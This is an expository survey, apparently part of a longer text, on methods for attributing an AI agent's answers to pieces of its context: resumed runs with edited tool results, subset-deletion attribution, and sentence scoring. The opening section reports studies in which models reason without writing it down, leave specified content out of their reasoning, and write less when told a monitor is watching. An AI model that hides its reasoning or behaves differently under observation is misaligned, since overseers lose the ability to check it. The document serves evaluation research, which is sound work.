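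Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes, from tests run before several models were released, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the full report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

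In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with only about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

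*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of where these abilities come from. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

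This makes provenance labels harder to assign. When a detail appears in a trace with no source or explanation, an annotator might attribute it to memory, but a model that can silently solve a 40-minute problem may have worked it out. The quick, silent fix for django-11451 in Song's tests would be weaker evidence of memory if it came from a newer model, though the fact that it matched lines in a file the model hadn't seen would still be evidence.

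Evaluators may also accidentally reduce an agent's visible reasoning if their prompt announces an audit. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less of it when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技.

### Resuming a run from the middle

A more direct test is to change one thing partway through a run. The evaluator saves the agent's state at a chosen turn, including the conversation and any files it has edited. The evaluator then deletes or alters one tool result, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this many times. The agent also has to continue many times from the same point with the result unchanged. The effect of the tool result is

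effect = P(pass | result unchanged) − P(pass | result changed)

This is the context gain for one tool result, measured from one point in one run. Everything before the chosen turn stays the same, whereas changing the whole task before the run can change every turn.

The unchanged resumptions matter because evaluators usually pick a run that passed. The agent may have been lucky after that turn, so some of the unchanged resumptions will often fail. Without this comparison, the evaluator would blame the edit for failures that would have happened anyway.

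Suppose a search agent opens a page at turn 8 that names the television series, and later gives the right answer. The evaluator resumes the run 50 times in each of four conditions:

| Change at turn 8 | Right answer | Name planted in the edited page | Another answer or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Page removed | 41 | 0 | 9 |
| Page removed and other copies blocked | 14 | 0 | 36 |
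| Page edited to name a different series | 12 | 33 | 5 |

Removing the page lowers the pass rate from 90% to 82%, an effect of 8 points (95% interval roughly −6 to 22). The page's effect seems small, but suppose the resumed traces show that the agent usually found the same information elsewhere. When the evaluator also blocks the other copies, the pass rate falls to 28%, an effect of 62 points (95% interval about 47 to 77).

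So at least 62 of every 90 successes from this point (about 69%) needed the name from some page. The 14 successes with every copy blocked could have come from memory or from clues the agent collected before turn 8. When the page names a different series, the agent gives the planted name nearly three times as often as the right one, so its answer usually follows the page over any other information it has.

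Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran this kind of test on an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent answered questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and saw up to ten passages per search. The team deleted one passage at a time and reran the agent from that point, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They gave each passage a single score that combined its effects on the final answer, the next search query and the number of turns.

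The median effect was zero on all three measures, but 35.7% of the passages helped on the combined score after failing to help a model that read the passage alone. The team calls these passages bridge evidence. One identified Lingle as Hawaii's sixth governor but didn't give her party. The agent learned from it whom to search for. An annotator who looked only for the answer in the trace could easily overlook such a passage.

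The 35.7% figure probably overstates how many passages the agent needed. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer (by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the next query (by 0.05), and added 0.13 turns. If a third of the passages had been important and the rest irrelevant, deletions should have made the answers worse on average. More likely, many deletions sent the agent down a different path, sometimes to a better answer.

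The team did only one rerun for each deletion, with the model's random sampling switched off, so they can't tell whether a score changed because the passage was important or because of this kind of accident. They could estimate how common such accidents are by making trivial edits, such as swapping one irrelevant passage for another, and counting how often the score changed.

A small change can redirect an agent within a step. In an experiment described in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the first action that a web agent had chosen, so it had to choose another. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28.1% of the time, and the pages it reached in the two runs shared about half of their words. Comparing the two runs turn by turn would mean little after that, but evaluators can still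 compare final pass rates over many runs.

Some systems use far fewer runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restarts coding agents at selected turns to produce a training signal. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at turn 12 and passed the hidden tests, while an alternative from the same turn failed, so the original edit scored 1 − 0 = 1. In another, the original edit failed because of a typo in an error message, and a slightly different edit passed. A developer can average such noisy scores over thousands of training runs, but one pair of runs is too little evidence for an evaluator explaining a particular pass.

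*TRACER* (a method for shortening agents' tool results, not the claim-annotation scheme of the same name) uses three pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair share a random seed, which removes some of the chance variation between them, though probably less once their contexts contain different text.

### Deleting many pieces of the context

Resuming a run is expensive, and removing one page at a time can miss redundant evidence. *ContextCite* (2024) introduced a different approach for single answers. It splits the context into sources, such as sentences, and removes many random subsets of them. For each reduced context, it calculates how probable the model's original answer would be, without generating a new one. It then fits a linear model:

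log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is 1 for a source that stayed in the context and 0 for one that was removed, and w is the source's score. Twenty sources have more than a million subsets, so the method tests only a sample. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite fits the scores with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small scores to zero. This lets it work with relatively few subsets when only a few sources matter.

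To see how the scores work, suppose the context has two pages, A and B. Log-odds of 2 mean the model has about an 88% chance of giving the answer, and log-odds of −2 mean about a 12% chance.

| Pages kept | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed | Memory is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B only | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Effect of removing A alone** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
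| **Linear score for A** | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Page A's linear score is the average log-odds with the page minus the average without it (ignoring the shrinkage from Lasso). When either page is enough, removing A alone has no effect, but its linear score is 2 because it matters in the subsets without B. The linear score is also 2 when the model needs both pages, so an evaluator can distinguish the two cases only by also calculating the effect of removing A alone.

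Neither number helps when the model can answer from memory, because the evaluator can't delete what the model learned in training. Every source in the context then scores about zero. So when all the scores are near zero, the answer may have come from memory, or from the wording of the question if the evaluator left the question in place.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted attribution to agents. They first reveal a trace one component at a time, such as a user message or tool result, and measure how much each component raises the probability of the agent's final action. They then score the sentences in the most influential components by adding two quantities:

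drop = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without the sentence)

hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | context)

A high drop means that the action depended on the sentence, and a high hold means that the sentence alone was nearly enough to produce the action. In one test, an agent opened an internal memo with a tool and answered questions about it. The memo's highest-scoring lines contained the facts in the answer, which were a safe's new combination and a new meeting place.

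That is an easy case, because the model could not have known the combination in advance. If a model already knows an answer, it may give that answer after reading any single sentence, so even irrelevant sentences will have a high hold. Measuring the answer's probability with no context would reveal the problem.

Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B, checking whether it picked sentences that all five human annotators had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for ContextCite. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 matches out of 16, so the difference may be due to chance. The annotators also marked the sentences they thought should have influenced the agent, which may not be the ones that did.

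*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a larger test, which used 1,349 labelled runs, mostly from security tests. The method removed one component at a time and measured the change in the action's probability. It ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs. This fell to 12.0% when the agent was carrying out the user's task and the cause lay further back than the previous component. Those runs had about seven earlier components on average, so choosing one at random would have done about as well.

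A likely reason is that the answer is overdetermined. The labelled cause is often the user's request, and the agent's later turns imply what the request was, so deleting it changes little. Revealing the components in order gives the request credit before those later turns appear. This method found the cause in 46.9% of the same cases, but it did worse across the whole benchmark, at 36.9%.

### When the agent goes back for the page

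Testing every turn by resuming the run would take far too many runs. For a 50-turn trace, 50 changed and 50 unchanged resumptions at each turn would require 5,000 partial runs, equivalent to about 2,500 full ones. The intervals would still be wide. In the television example, narrowing the first interval to 5 points either way would take about 365 runs per condition. Annotators can pick out the turns where an important detail first appears, so that evaluators test only those.

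Attribution by deletion takes less computation because the agent doesn't have to act again, but it requires token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide. *AttriBoT* saves computation by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but finds that smaller stand-ins give less faithful scores. An open stand-in for a commercial model also may not have memorized the same fixes, so its scores can make the context look essential when the real agent could have answered from memory.

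Edits can also leave the trace incoherent. If the evaluator deletes a page but keeps a later turn where the agent writes that the page confirmed its guess, the agent's behaviour may change because the text no longer makes sense. Resuming from the edited turn avoids this, since the agent rewrites all the later turns. Earlier turns can still conflict with the edit. For example, a search result at turn 7 might show the real name of the series beside a link to a page that now gives a different name, so the evaluator has to change the search result too.

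Agents may look for a missing page again. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often kept querying a source after getting results they had judged useless. Blocking every copy prevents the agent from finding the page elsewhere, but it also makes the task harder than the original. Removing only one copy tests whether the agent needed that particular page, while blocking them all tests whether it needed the information from any page. In the television example, the effects were 8 points and 62 points respectively, so an evaluator should report which one they measured.

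The same study replays a branch in which the agent must answer immediately from its history so far. Evaluators can use this as a quick first check. If the agent can already name the series at turn 7, it didn't need the page it opened at turn 8, although it may have used the page to confirm the name. Each attempt takes only one short reply, so the evaluator can make several at every turn and do full reruns only at the point where the right answer starts to appear.
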